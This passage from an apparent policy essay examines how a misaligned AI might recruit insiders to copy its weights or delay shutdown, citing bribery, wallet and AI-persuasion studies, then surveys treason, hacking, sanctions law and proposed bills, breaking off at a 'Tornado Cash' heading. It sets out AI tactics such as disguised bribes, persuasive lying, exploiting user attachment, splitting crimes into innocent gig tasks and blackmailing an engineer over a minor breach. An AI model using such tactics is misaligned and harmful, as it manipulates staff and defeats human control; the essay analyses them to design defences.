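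Several changes to the conditions had effects of about the same size and direction in all three places. An earlier version of the work, *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?* (Armantier and Boly, 2008), reports that higher wages made graders less likely to accept the bribe, both in the laboratory and in the field. That supports paying people with sensitive access well. The similarity between laboratory and field results also gives some reason to trust laboratory findings about which conditions make bribery more or less common, although the bribe in this case was for a mark on one exam paper.

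### Lost wallets

The earlier inequality treated a person's moral reluctance to help, m, as a fixed amount that a large enough payment would outweigh. A much bigger experiment suggests that this reluctance can rise with the payment. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries. Each transparent wallet held business cards, a shopping list and a key, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee at the counter would email the owner.

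Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. The money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also used wallets containing $94.15. Reporting rates there were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one.

The pattern was much the same whether or not security cameras or other people were present, so fear of punishment did not seem to explain it. More than 98 per cent of the money came back in the wallets that the researchers checked, so people were not returning the wallet and keeping the cash. Concern for the owner explains part of the result, because people were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which is valuable only to its owner. Cohn and colleagues attribute the effect of the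 money mainly to "theft aversion", a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money.

If the same applied to an engineer, an offer of $50 million might repel her more than one of $50,000, because she could no longer tell herself that she was doing the AI a small favour. An AI that understood this might start small, as Ames did on his own initiative, or avoid anything that looked like a bribe. It could describe the money as a consultancy fee, or as her share of wealth that the AI would create. Nobody in particular would have lost that wealth, so taking a share might not feel like theft. The wallet experiment therefore suggests that a company should keep it clear to its staff that helping the AI would be wrong, since the AI would try to obscure this.

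Extending the rising line much further would be a mistake, because a plausible bribe of $10 million is more than 100,000 times the largest sum in any wallet. Someone who refuses it may be giving up her parents' medical care or the chance never to work again, a far larger sacrifice than the good dinner that $94 would buy. The guilt of taking the money might keep pace with the sum all the way up, or it might level off at a few thousand dollars.

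Researchers have good reasons not to test how people respond to offers as large as $10 million. Real offers would be very expensive if even a few people accepted, and fake ones would use deception to tempt people into serious crimes, which could ruin their lives. Ethics boards would be unlikely to approve either test. The record of spying cases also provides little evidence about such large offers, because only four of the 172 people whose payments are known made $1 million or more, and at least one of those four began spying for much less.

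### Persuasion without payment

Some people would help an AI because it had convinced them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

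To give the human side a strong chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, while the AI models moved it about 14 points more. After the researchers coached 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them, the gap narrowed to 4.1 points. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

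The AI models seem to have been more persuasive because they made more factual claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered much less, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner was making things up. A misaligned AI could therefore lie to an engineer without losing much credibility. Software might catch more of the lies than the engineer would, since Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims.

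People can agree with a policy without acting on it, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21 pence.

These effects faded over the following months. Five to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

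That decay would help a company more against a conspiracy lasting years, which would need the engineer to stay convinced, than against the copying of a set of weights, which might take an afternoon. An AI that works with her every day can also repeat and adapt its argument. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. Their participants were also strangers to the persuader and had at most £1 to lose. There is no comparable evidence that a conversation can persuade someone to break the law, betray her colleagues and risk prison. The engineer would have stronger reasons to resist than the participants did, but she would also have known the AI for much longer.

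### Attachment to a particular model

Users can also become attached to an AI that is not trying to recruit them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, describing GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and its successors as cold and soulless. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced that it would withdraw it again in February 2026.

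*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments from the first days after users lost GPT-4o. One Japanese user compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of personal attachment, such as companionship, in 402 (27 per cent). But many objections were practical. Some users complained that they had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without notice, and others that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

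Some of the users organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and classed 6,262, or 11 per cent, as about collective action to keep the model. Another 5,566 were about users' rights and the governance of AI. A small number of very active people could have written many of these posts, and people indifferent to the change had little reason to post.

The protest got OpenAI to reverse its decision for a time, without anybody offering a bribe. Protesting to a company about its product is lawful, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o organised the campaign or that its users were helping a misaligned AI. But one researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and that this is a safety problem in itself. If a company had to withdraw a dangerous model, delaying even a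 few days to calm its customers might help the model, as the official's delay would in the earlier example.

Attachment is likely to produce many more such protesters than collaborators, for the reason Tullock gave about revolutions. But an insider who felt the same way could do much more than post. She might see herself as protecting a friend, and would not fit the usual picture of a bribed employee. Unlike people who favour AI succession on principle, she might care about one model and be glad to see its rivals switched off.

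### How many people would accept

Known spying is extremely rare. About four million people held US security clearances in 2015. Herbig's latest group includes 67 Americans, not all of whom held clearances. Even if they all had, and the number of clearance holders had been constant since 1990, the rate would be about one known spy a year for every 1.5 million clearance holders.

That figure can't be used to estimate how many people would accept a large offer, because few of the four million ever received one. Foreign intelligence services have a limited number of officers and approach targets carefully. An AI that works with every employee could approach all of them with little effort, and might find willing people whom no foreign service had noticed. However, most spies volunteered, and anyone with a clearance could have done the same. Almost none did, which suggests real reluctance. But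 a volunteer had to risk making contact and could usually expect less than $100,000, so the record is better evidence of how people respond to modest sums than to very large ones.

The experiments suggest that a higher share of people will commit minor wrongs. Officials in the bribery game did what the firm wanted 44 per cent of the time, even when they risked losing everything. In the wallet study, 28 per cent of the wallets with $94 went unreported, although some employees may just not have bothered to write. Most people who would bend a rule in a game or neglect to send an email would presumably still refuse to help a dangerous AI escape.

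So the share of people who would accept a life-changing offer is above zero and probably well below the rates in the laboratory, but the research on spying and bribery does not rule out anything from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Suppose that 300 employees of an AI company could each steal the model weights without help, and that an AI could approach them all without anyone reporting it. The chance that at least one of them would accept is about 3 per cent if the rate is one in 10,000, 26 per cent if it is one in 1,000, and 95 per cent if it is one in 100.

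The share of employees who would accept would also change with circumstances. Someone who would refuse today might accept after a divorce, after being passed over for promotion, or during a month when the AI seemed to be winning. More people would therefore accept at some point in a year than on any given day, and an AI that knew the staff well could wait for such a moment.

Cohn and colleagues give a company's leaders a reason to doubt that knowing their own people would let them do better than this. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict how Americans would treat the wallets. The public expected reporting to fall from 73 per cent with no money to 55 per cent with $94, and the economists expected a slight fall, but it rose. Both groups were too cynical, and leaders could as easily be too generous about a trusted colleague. To measure the share directly,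 a company would have to make its staff realistic false offers, much as the FBI does with suspected spies. A test offer of $50 million would work only on employees who believed someone would really pay it.

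## Treason and other criminal law

Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen went to prison for espionage, which American law defines around foreign governments. An engineer who copied model weights for an AI would betray her employer in much the same way, but no foreign government would receive anything. Treason law punishes betrayal itself, but the American definition is too narrow to cover her. Legislators wrote most of the offences that do cover her with thieves and hackers in mind.

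### The American law of treason

The US Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or siding with its enemies while giving them "aid and comfort". A conviction requires two witnesses to the same act or a confession in open court. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson explained that the framers made the crime hard to prove because they feared that a government would use the charge against peaceful opponents, and that juries would convict innocent people because of passion, perjury or weak evidence.

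Only someone who owes allegiance to the United States can commit treason, but that includes almost anyone living there. Justice Field told a California jury in 1863 that both citizens and foreigners owe a temporary allegiance to the government they live under. A foreign engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco could therefore be guilty of treason, while a foreigner who hosted the AI's servers from abroad could not.

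The word "enemies" is a bigger obstacle. The men on trial in 1863 had bought a schooner and cannon to raid American shipping for the Confederacy. Field instructed the jury that an enemy is always the subject of a foreign power in open hostility with the United States, so Confederate rebels were not enemies even during the Civil War. The Heritage Foundation's *The Treason Clause* (2025) gives a slightly wider modern definition, a "foreign state, group, or person who owes no allegiance" to the country. An AI that an American company built and runs in an American data centre is not foreign, and the law does not treat it as a person.

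Prosecutors have tried to apply the word "enemy" to a group that was not a state. In 2006 they indicted Adam Gadahn for treason for aiding al-Qaeda, but a drone strike killed him in 2015 before he was tried. Congress probably could not make helping a rogue AI treason by declaring the AI an enemy, because Field held that Congress can neither extend nor define treason and may only set the punishment. He also said that courts follow the political branches in deciding whether to recognise a new government, but treating an AI as a foreign power would stretch that rule and might give the AI a legal standing it could use. The position would be different if a hostile state ran the AI or allied with it, because someone who knowingly helped the AI might then also be helping that state.

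The other form of treason, levying war, would apply only when it was too late to matter. Field said that it requires "an assemblage of persons in force", and Justia's *Levying War* notes that Chief Justice John Marshall had earlier confined it to the actual waging of war. An AI that broke into power stations or commanded drones would not have assembled anyone. If it did gather armed followers, everyone who knowingly joined the conspiracy and played any part in it, however small, would be as guilty as those who fought, but by then the AI would hardly depend on one engineer.

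Two Supreme Court cases about German saboteurs who landed from submarines in June 1942 show what counts as aid. Anthony Cramer, a naturalised American, met one of them, his old friend Werner Thiel, in public places where FBI agents watched them drink and talk. The Court overturned Cramer's treason conviction because the agents' testimony did not show that the meetings had helped Germany at all. Cramer had also put most of Thiel's $3,600 in his safe-deposit box. Justice Jackson wrote that charges about the money would have made "a quite different case", but the prosecution had withdrawn them for lack of proof.

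In *Haupt v. United States* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the life sentence of a man convicted of treason for sheltering his saboteur son for six days, helping him buy a car, and going with him to seek a job at a factory that made parts for bomb sights. Many fathers do such favours, but these advanced the son's mission. By that standard, renting a storage unit for an AI's servers would count as aid, but a long chat with the AI at work would not.

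The accused must also intend to betray the country. The judge told the jury to acquit Hans Haupt if he only wanted to help his son "as an individual". The jurors evidently thought he wanted more than that. They had heard that he planned to return to Germany after the war and would sooner kill his son than send him to fight Germans. Someone attached to a particular model, like the GPT-4o users who called it a friend, could raise the same defence with a better chance of success, because she might wish the United States no harm. A helper who only wanted money could make a similar argument, but juries may infer that people intend the natural consequences of their acts.

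Even if a court stretched all these terms to cover an AI, prosecutors would struggle to find two witnesses. In Haupt's case, at least two FBI agents had watched the building continuously for five days. But an AI could make an offer to an engineer at her desk with nobody else present, and she could copy the weights alone that night. A computer log could support the testimony of two witnesses but could not replace it.

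Jackson pointed to an easier course, in which Congress bans particular dangerous acts regardless of the offender's loyalty. Justia's *Doubtful State of the Law of Treason Today* describes how the authorities have largely avoided the difficulties of treason law by punishing similar conduct as other crimes. Prosecutors charged Ames with espionage, for instance, and the last person convicted of treason in an American court lost his appeal in 1952.

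### Britain's foreign-power condition

Britain recently enacted broader offences of this kind. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, a person who obtains or discloses protected information for a foreign power can go to prison for life, and a separate offence covers trade secrets, which would probably include model weights. Both offences depend on a "foreign power condition", which the Act defines in *Part 1 Espionage, sabotage and persons acting for foreign powers*. The conduct must be for or on behalf of a foreign power, for example because that power instigated or directed it, and the person must either know this or be someone who "ought reasonably to know" it.

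The prosecution needs neither a second witness nor proof that the defendant intended to betray the country. But an AI acting for itself is not a foreign power, so these offences would not cover an engineer in London who stole weights for it, just as US treason law would not cover her American counterpart.

Some of the drafting in the UK's National Security Act would still be useful in a law about AI. According to the Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023), it is an offence to accept, or agree to accept, a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service without a legitimate reason. Similar wording would cover an engineer who had agreed to accept money from an AI but had not yet received any. The legal blog emptycity, in *The curious section 3 of the new National Security Act*, points out that the Act contains two versions of the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence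 service. One requires an intention to assist it, and the other requires only that the conduct is likely to do so and that the person ought to have realised this.

### Theft, hacking and bribery

An engineer who steals weights for an AI commits a crime whatever the AI's legal status, because the weights belong to her employer. American law punishes anyone who takes a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. This covers an engineer who sells the weights, but it is less clear whether it covers one who frees the AI out of conviction. She gains nothing and an AI cannot legally own anything, so her lawyer could argue that the theft was not for anyone's economic benefit.

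Computer-misuse law has a different gap. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not exceed their authorised access by opening files they are entitled to open, even for an improper purpose. An engineer whose job is to move weights might therefore not break this law by copying them, though she would if she used a colleague's password.

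An official who delays a shutdown order could be charged with bribery if the AI paid her or promised her something. The federal offence covers an official who agrees to receive anything of value in return for being influenced, so it should not matter that the offer came from a machine. If the AI persuaded her without offering anything, she probably committed no crime.

### When the other party cannot be guilty

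Prosecutors normally charge helpers with conspiracy or with aiding someone else's crime, but neither charge works well against a person who helped an AI. A conspiracy is an agreement between at least two people. American federal courts have held that a suspect who agrees only with an undercover agent has not conspired, because the agent never meant to commit the crime. Some states will convict a person who merely believed he had a willing partner, but their laws still refer to another person. An engineer whose only partner is an AI has probably not conspired under either rule.

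A person can be convicted of aiding an offence only if there was an offence to aid. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under English law an accessory can be guilty even if the main offender is not. But an AI differs from a defendant who escapes conviction, because it has no legal personality and, in the law's eyes, no mind that could be guilty. Suppose an engineer gives an AI a password and the AI uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The engineer would have aided a crime if a person had broken in, but because an AI did, a court might find that there was no crime for her to aid.

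Under an old rule, courts hold a person guilty of a crime he commits through someone innocent. Krook recounts an English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife had committed no crime because she didn't know about the poison. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself.

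This rule suits a person who directs an AI to attack a victim. It fits less well when the AI made the plan and the person only supplied a password. A prosecutor could argue that the person caused the break-in by making it possible, and a judge might agree, but neither the prosecutor nor the person could be sure of that beforehand. This uncertainty matters for deterrence because people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

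There is no gap if the person carries out the crime himself. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his chatbot companion that he meant to kill the Queen and received encouraging replies. Police later arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but Chail was still guilty.

### Crimes in harmless pieces

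An AI can avoid needing a guilty helper by dividing the work. In Krook's example, an agent planning a terrorist attack hires people on a gig platform to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the location of a big sporting event and buy tickets to it. Each task is legal, and a worker who receives only one of them knows nothing of the attack. English law calls such a worker an innocent agent.

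Agents can already hire people in this way. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people, including one to meet a user called David at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Some users have called the site a scam, and this job is far less serious than a terrorist attack, but the arrangement of user, agent and hired worker is the same.

Krook considers five scenarios: a misaligned agent, a user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime, an unknown user, a group of users, and a network of agents that instruct one another. In each, he asks whether the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker would be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. In one, the user who meant to commit a crime is clearly liable. In 10, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected. In the other nine, Krook finds no liability.

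The figure of nine overstates how many people would escape liability, because five of the nine are the AI itself, which is never liable. The count also doesn't measure how often each scenario would occur. The misaligned agent scenario is more informative on its own. A user asks an agent to make money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise meetings. The user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one, so neither is liable. The hired workers are liable only if they knew what they were doing, and the same is true of workers in the other four scenarios.

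A worker who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing it. Krook also expects that when nobody can identify the user, police will want to hold the workers responsible because they are the only people in reach. He proposes going further and making workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of a guilty mind, for risks that have become common knowledge. Strict liability might lead the man renting a storage unit to ask why his client never appears on a call, but it could also punish someone whom a capable AI had deceived with forged documents and a convincing story.

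### Three American bills

Members of Congress have proposed several bills in response to dangerous AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes prison for people who try to evade the ban. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in early October 2026. The news site MeriTalk reports that it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who operate or develop AI agents that hack. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following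 OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

| Bill | Whom it would reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or organisation that tries to break or get round the ban or the pause | Up to 20 years in prison for people; a "corporate death penalty" for organisations |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage; developers who knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil liability for developers; operators would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
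| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies whose systems used over $100 million of computing power and bring in at least $500 million a year | Civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early October 2026, and MeriTalk reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of the bills would make helping an AI a crime in itself, nor do the existing offences described above.

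The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest. An engineer who copied a superintelligent system to a server outside the company and ran it there might well be deploying it, and anyone who hid a copy from the agency responsible for destroying it might be evading the ban. But the penalty would depend on whether the system was capable enough to fall under the ban or the pause, which a jury might find hard to judge. A misaligned AI could also be dangerous without being that capable.

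The Hawley and Murphy bill could apply to a collaborator who knowingly ran an escaped AI on rented servers, if the AI then hacked someone. It would be less likely to apply to the engineer who let the AI out, who is neither its operator nor, in the usual sense, its developer. The Kill Switch Act would put pressure on a company whose managers were slow to carry out a shutdown order. It would not punish a government official who delayed signing the order, and its penalties would fall on the company even if one bribed manager had caused the delay.

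### What a purpose-built offence would need

A new offence could avoid most of these gaps by making it a crime to knowingly help an AI system escape, or stay outside, the control of the people with lawful authority over it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the AI was misaligned, that it belonged to a foreign power, that it could form a criminal intention or that a second person was guilty. The engineer's motive would not matter either, so she could not defend herself by saying that she had only helped a friend.

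The offence should cover people who supply access, computers, money, a false identity or a hiding place. It should also cover attempts and, as in the British Act, agreeing to accept a reward. It should not cover speech, such as arguing publicly that an AI deserves its freedom, even though the argument may be wrong and may help the AI. The framers of the treason clause were right to worry about governments that treat opinions as betrayal. For the same reason, an official who hesitates over a shutdown should face no charge unless she delayed in return for a benefit or to help the AI escape.

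Some conduct is harmful only if the AI concerned is dangerous. Renting a server to an AI agent is normally an ordinary business transaction, but it could be catastrophic if the agent is an escaped system. A wider ban on dealings would therefore need an official declaration that a particular system is hostile, much as laws against material support for terrorism rely on a government list. The developer knows its system best, but a company should not be able to make conduct criminal by announcing that its system is hostile, and it might delay the announcement for commercial reasons. A government agency could make the declaration within hours, provided that a judge reviewed it within days and it lapsed unless the agency renewed it.

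The narrower offence of helping a system escape its developer's control would have to apply to every advanced system from the beginning. An AI may need human help most during its first escape, before anyone has declared it hostile. The declaration would later add duties for landlords, cloud companies and gig workers, once they had some chance of knowing about those duties.

The hardest element to settle is how much a helper must know. The decision in Cramer's case quotes a Polish law of the time that set a prison term of at least 10 years for deliberately helping the enemy in war and at most three for doing so unintentionally. A similar division would make sense for AI. The serious offence would require that helpers knew they were dealing with the system or deliberately avoided finding out. A much lighter offence could apply to people who ignored clear signs of this after a public declaration.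 The man who rented a storage unit before anyone had heard of the AI would not have committed either offence.

A French law of 1939, quoted in the same decision, punished people who knew of planned treason or espionage and failed to report it. A similar duty to report offers from an AI would make people who refuse an offer more likely to expose it. But it would also make a frightened employee who waited a week to report an offender, and the AI could exploit that.

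### Researchers who bargain with AIs

A law this broad could hinder useful research. Forethought has considered offers of resources to an AI in return for not rebelling. Researchers could also promise a system money, computing time or the preservation of its weights if it admits to goals that its developers did not intend. A researcher who kept such a promise would knowingly be giving something of value to a misaligned AI. Researchers might also pose as willing collaborators to find out what an AI would ask them to do. If they feared prosecution, they might stop this work, and companies would lose a way to learn that a system was misaligned before it did harm.

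The main offence concerns control, so it would not cover most of this work. Promising an AI a reward for honesty does not help it escape. A reward that weakened its controllers' position, such as more computing power or an account of its own, would be a problem. The law could allow even that if the company approved the bargain in writing beforehand, someone outside the research team kept a record, and nobody gave the AI more access than the company had approved. Independent researchers could register with a public body instead of getting company approval.

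Prior approval also prevents people from using research as a false excuse. An engineer who had taken a bribe would probably say she had been running an experiment, and without a record of approved experiments, that might be hard to disprove at trial.

This does not remove every drawback. An AI has more reason to confess if it believes that people will keep their side of the bargain, and it would have good reason to doubt that if a government could later declare it hostile and ban all dealings with it, including the promised payment. An exception for bargains that a company had approved before the declaration would preserve some trust, but governments would find it hard to defend paying an AI that had since attacked someone.

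### Large offers, secrecy and a winning AI

Even a well-drafted offence would do little to deter someone who received a very large offer, because there is no limit on how far the offer could exceed what the person would accept for risking the maximum prison sentence. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, that maximum would be 20 years. A purpose-built offence would mainly help by making conviction more likely, since an engineer could no longer hope that a court would find there was no crime to aid.

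Deferred payment makes the crime harder to prove. In a footnote to the Cramer decision, the U.S. Supreme Court mentions accepting pay from an enemy as one of the rare acts that could itself show disloyalty. An engineer who has only been promised money has not accepted any, so prosecutors would have nothing to seize and would need a record of her conversation with the AI. A ban on agreeing to accept a reward makes her conduct criminal but no easier to discover. If the AI approached her in secret and nobody monitored its conversations, the ban might hardly change her chance of being caught.

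The threat of prosecution would also weaken if the AI seemed to be winning, and American history suggests it might not be fully reliable even if the AI lost. President Washington pardoned the two men convicted of treason after the Whiskey Rebellion of the 1790s. Prosecutors indicted Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, but never tried him. Governments often forgive defeated rebels because they have to live with them and their supporters. They would have less reason to forgive a few people who had secretly helped an AI for money. But if thousands had joined it, punishing them all might be impractical, and a potential helper could count on that.

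Jackson recounts that during the American Revolution, colonists were traitors under English law if they supported the new governments and traitors under colonial law if they supported the king. An official could face the same dilemma if people came to think that an AI might take power, because the AI could threaten to punish those who had resisted it. She would then face threats of punishment from both the government and the AI, and would have to guess which of them would be able to carry out its threat.

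### The hold that a small crime gives the AI

A harsh law can help a misaligned AI blackmail someone who has already helped it in a small way. Suppose an engineer shows an AI a confidential file because the AI says it needs the file to finish her work. The AI then tells her that she has committed a serious crime and threatens to report her unless she copies the weights.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the law punishes any help to an AI with the equivalent of $10 million, and that she has a 90 per cent chance of conviction if the AI reports her for showing the file. If she refuses to help further, her expected penalty is $9 million. If she copies the weights and thinks she has an even chance of being caught, it is $5 million, so the AI can recruit her without offering anything. If the penalty for showing the file were only $200,000, her expected penalty for refusing would be $180,000,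 and she would be better off stopping. Penalties should therefore rise steeply with the harm done, starting with a light one for the first minor breach.

An AI that is still under its developer's control would take a risk by carrying out this threat, because investigators would ask how it knew about the file. It might send an anonymous tip, and it could forge evidence of worse conduct than she had committed. A copy that had already escaped would have much less to lose. Coercion was rarely the main motive in Herbig's study of American spies. That suggests blackmail is a poor way to start recruiting people, but it doesn't show how often handlers used threats to stop someone from leaving.

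Leniency for early confession can stop the AI from controlling a helper through blackmail. If the engineer knows she can report the file within a few days and face a reprimand at most, the AI's threat to expose her has almost no force. Competition authorities use a related method against companies that secretly fix prices together. They don't prosecute the first company to confess. If an AI has several human helpers, the same rule would give each a reason to confess before the others.

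The US government got this partly wrong with the saboteurs of 1942. One of them escaped execution and testified against Cramer. Another, George Dasch, had gone to the FBI and reported the whole group before they sabotaged anything, but a military commission sentenced him to death, and President Roosevelt reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison. Hans Haupt, the father who had sheltered his son, volunteered information to the FBI after his arrest but still received a life sentence. A collaborator who knew about these cases would have little confidence that confessing would help her.

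The law would have to set the terms of leniency in advance, so that people who came forward did not depend on a prosecutor's goodwill. Someone who promptly reported a minor breach, before an investigation began, could have full immunity from prosecution but would have to give up anything the AI had paid them. Otherwise people could take the AI's money, confess, and keep it. Their employer would also have to protect them from retaliation, since fear of dismissal might otherwise stop them from reporting.

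An AI that understood these rules might skip small steps and ask for the weights at once. Someone who had copied the weights could hardly expect immunity, but it might still be worth offering her a much shorter sentence if she came forward within hours, since she may be the only person who knows where the copy went.

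## Sanctions and control over payments

Prosecutors usually reach a collaborator after she has acted. Sanctions can interfere earlier, because a government names a dangerous party, forbids people to deal with it and makes banks freeze its money. An AI trying to pay an engineer or rent a warehouse would have to get each payment past a bank that risks a fine for letting it through. No government is known to have sanctioned an AI system for acting on its own, so the best guide is how sanctions have worked against people, companies and, in one case, a piece of software.

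### How a sanction takes effect

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. Judge Don Willett (2024) writes in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the threat must also come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and that the President may block only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

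An executive order describes the conduct that concerns the President, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides who has engaged in it. OFAC designates a party by adding it to a public list. Once a party is listed, nobody in the United States and no American abroad may give it money, goods or services, or accept any from it, without a licence. Anyone holding the party's property must freeze it and report it to OFAC. According to the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), the freeze automatically extends to any company in which listed parties own half or more.

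Banks do most of the daily work of enforcing sanctions. Their software compares the names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallets in each payment with the sanctions list, staff check possible matches, and the bank freezes the money if a match is real. Banks are careful because OFAC can fine them even for breaches they didn't know about. The civil penalty clause reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Penalties* applies to anyone who violates a sanctions order or causes a violation, and does not mention intent. Under its guidelines, however, OFAC considers what the offender knew, and many honest mistakes end with a warning letter.

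The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. The dollar figure dates from January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation*. It would normally have risen a year later, but a government shutdown left no inflation figure for October 2025, so the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the increase, as its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains. A person who wilfully breaks sanctions, or helps someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile.

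A fine of twice the transaction grows with the offer, unlike the fixed penalty in the earlier worked example, so in theory it could deter a payment of any size. If the engineer keeps the AI's money but must pay double that amount if the AI loses and the authorities catch her, she loses on average whenever the chance of both happening is above one half. In the worked example, that chance was 0.855 when the AI had a 5 per cent chance of winning, and 0.45 when its chances were even. But the authorities cannot collect $100 million from someone who received $50 million and whose only other asset is a house. They could take only the payment and her other assets, and when the offer is very large, that is little more than forfeiture would take.

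### An AI built at home

An AI that an American company trained and runs in Virginia is not a threat from abroad, and possibly no foreign country or national has an interest in its weights or in any money it makes. The AI has no such interest of its own, because it is not a national of any country and cannot legally own anything. The Act is therefore least useful when an engineer is deciding whether to let the first copy out.

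The Act might later cover an escaped copy. Executive Order 13694, which OFAC used against Tornado Cash, covers harmful cyber activity that originates substantially outside the United States or is directed by people abroad. A copy that used servers in another country to steal trade secrets might meet that description, and a foreign front company holding its money would provide the foreign interest that the Act requires. But President Trump narrowed the order in June 2025 to apply only to foreign persons, so OFAC could list the front company but not an American who ran it.

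The Act also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, and most trade in information. Two federal judges relied on these exemptions in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. People could therefore probably keep talking to a listed AI and being persuaded by it. A defence lawyer might even argue that model weights are information, so sending them abroad is exempt too.

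### Material support for terrorism

A separate law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation. The Secretary of State can designate an organisation only if it is foreign, engages in terrorism or is able and willing to, and threatens Americans or national security. Support includes money, lodging, training, expert advice, communications equipment and people to work under the group's direction. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result. A bank that discovers it holds a designated group's money must retain the money and report it.

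The Supreme Court read the ban broadly in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group and several others wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed organisation, to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could make even this a crime. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help can free a group's other resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. The helper must know that the group is listed or engages in terrorism, but need not want to further its violence. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that peaceful advocacy should be criminal only if the helper knew or intended that it would assist terrorism.

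A similar ban for AI would cover someone who edited a listed system's public appeals at its request, even if she disapproved of its attacks. A columnist could still argue for the system's freedom on his own initiative, because the Court distinguished independent advocacy from work that a group directs or coordinates. A criminal offence written specifically for helping a misaligned AI would need a similar exception for independent advocacy.

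The existing ban could cover people who help a listed terrorist group that uses an AI, but an AI by itself is not really a foreign organisation. Roberts also took care not to suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations. An AI has no members whose freedom of association needs protecting, so a ban on helping an AI might survive a court challenge that would defeat a ban on helping an American political group. But the AI's human supporters do have that freedom, and they would probably be the ones to challenge the law.

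### Tornado Cash

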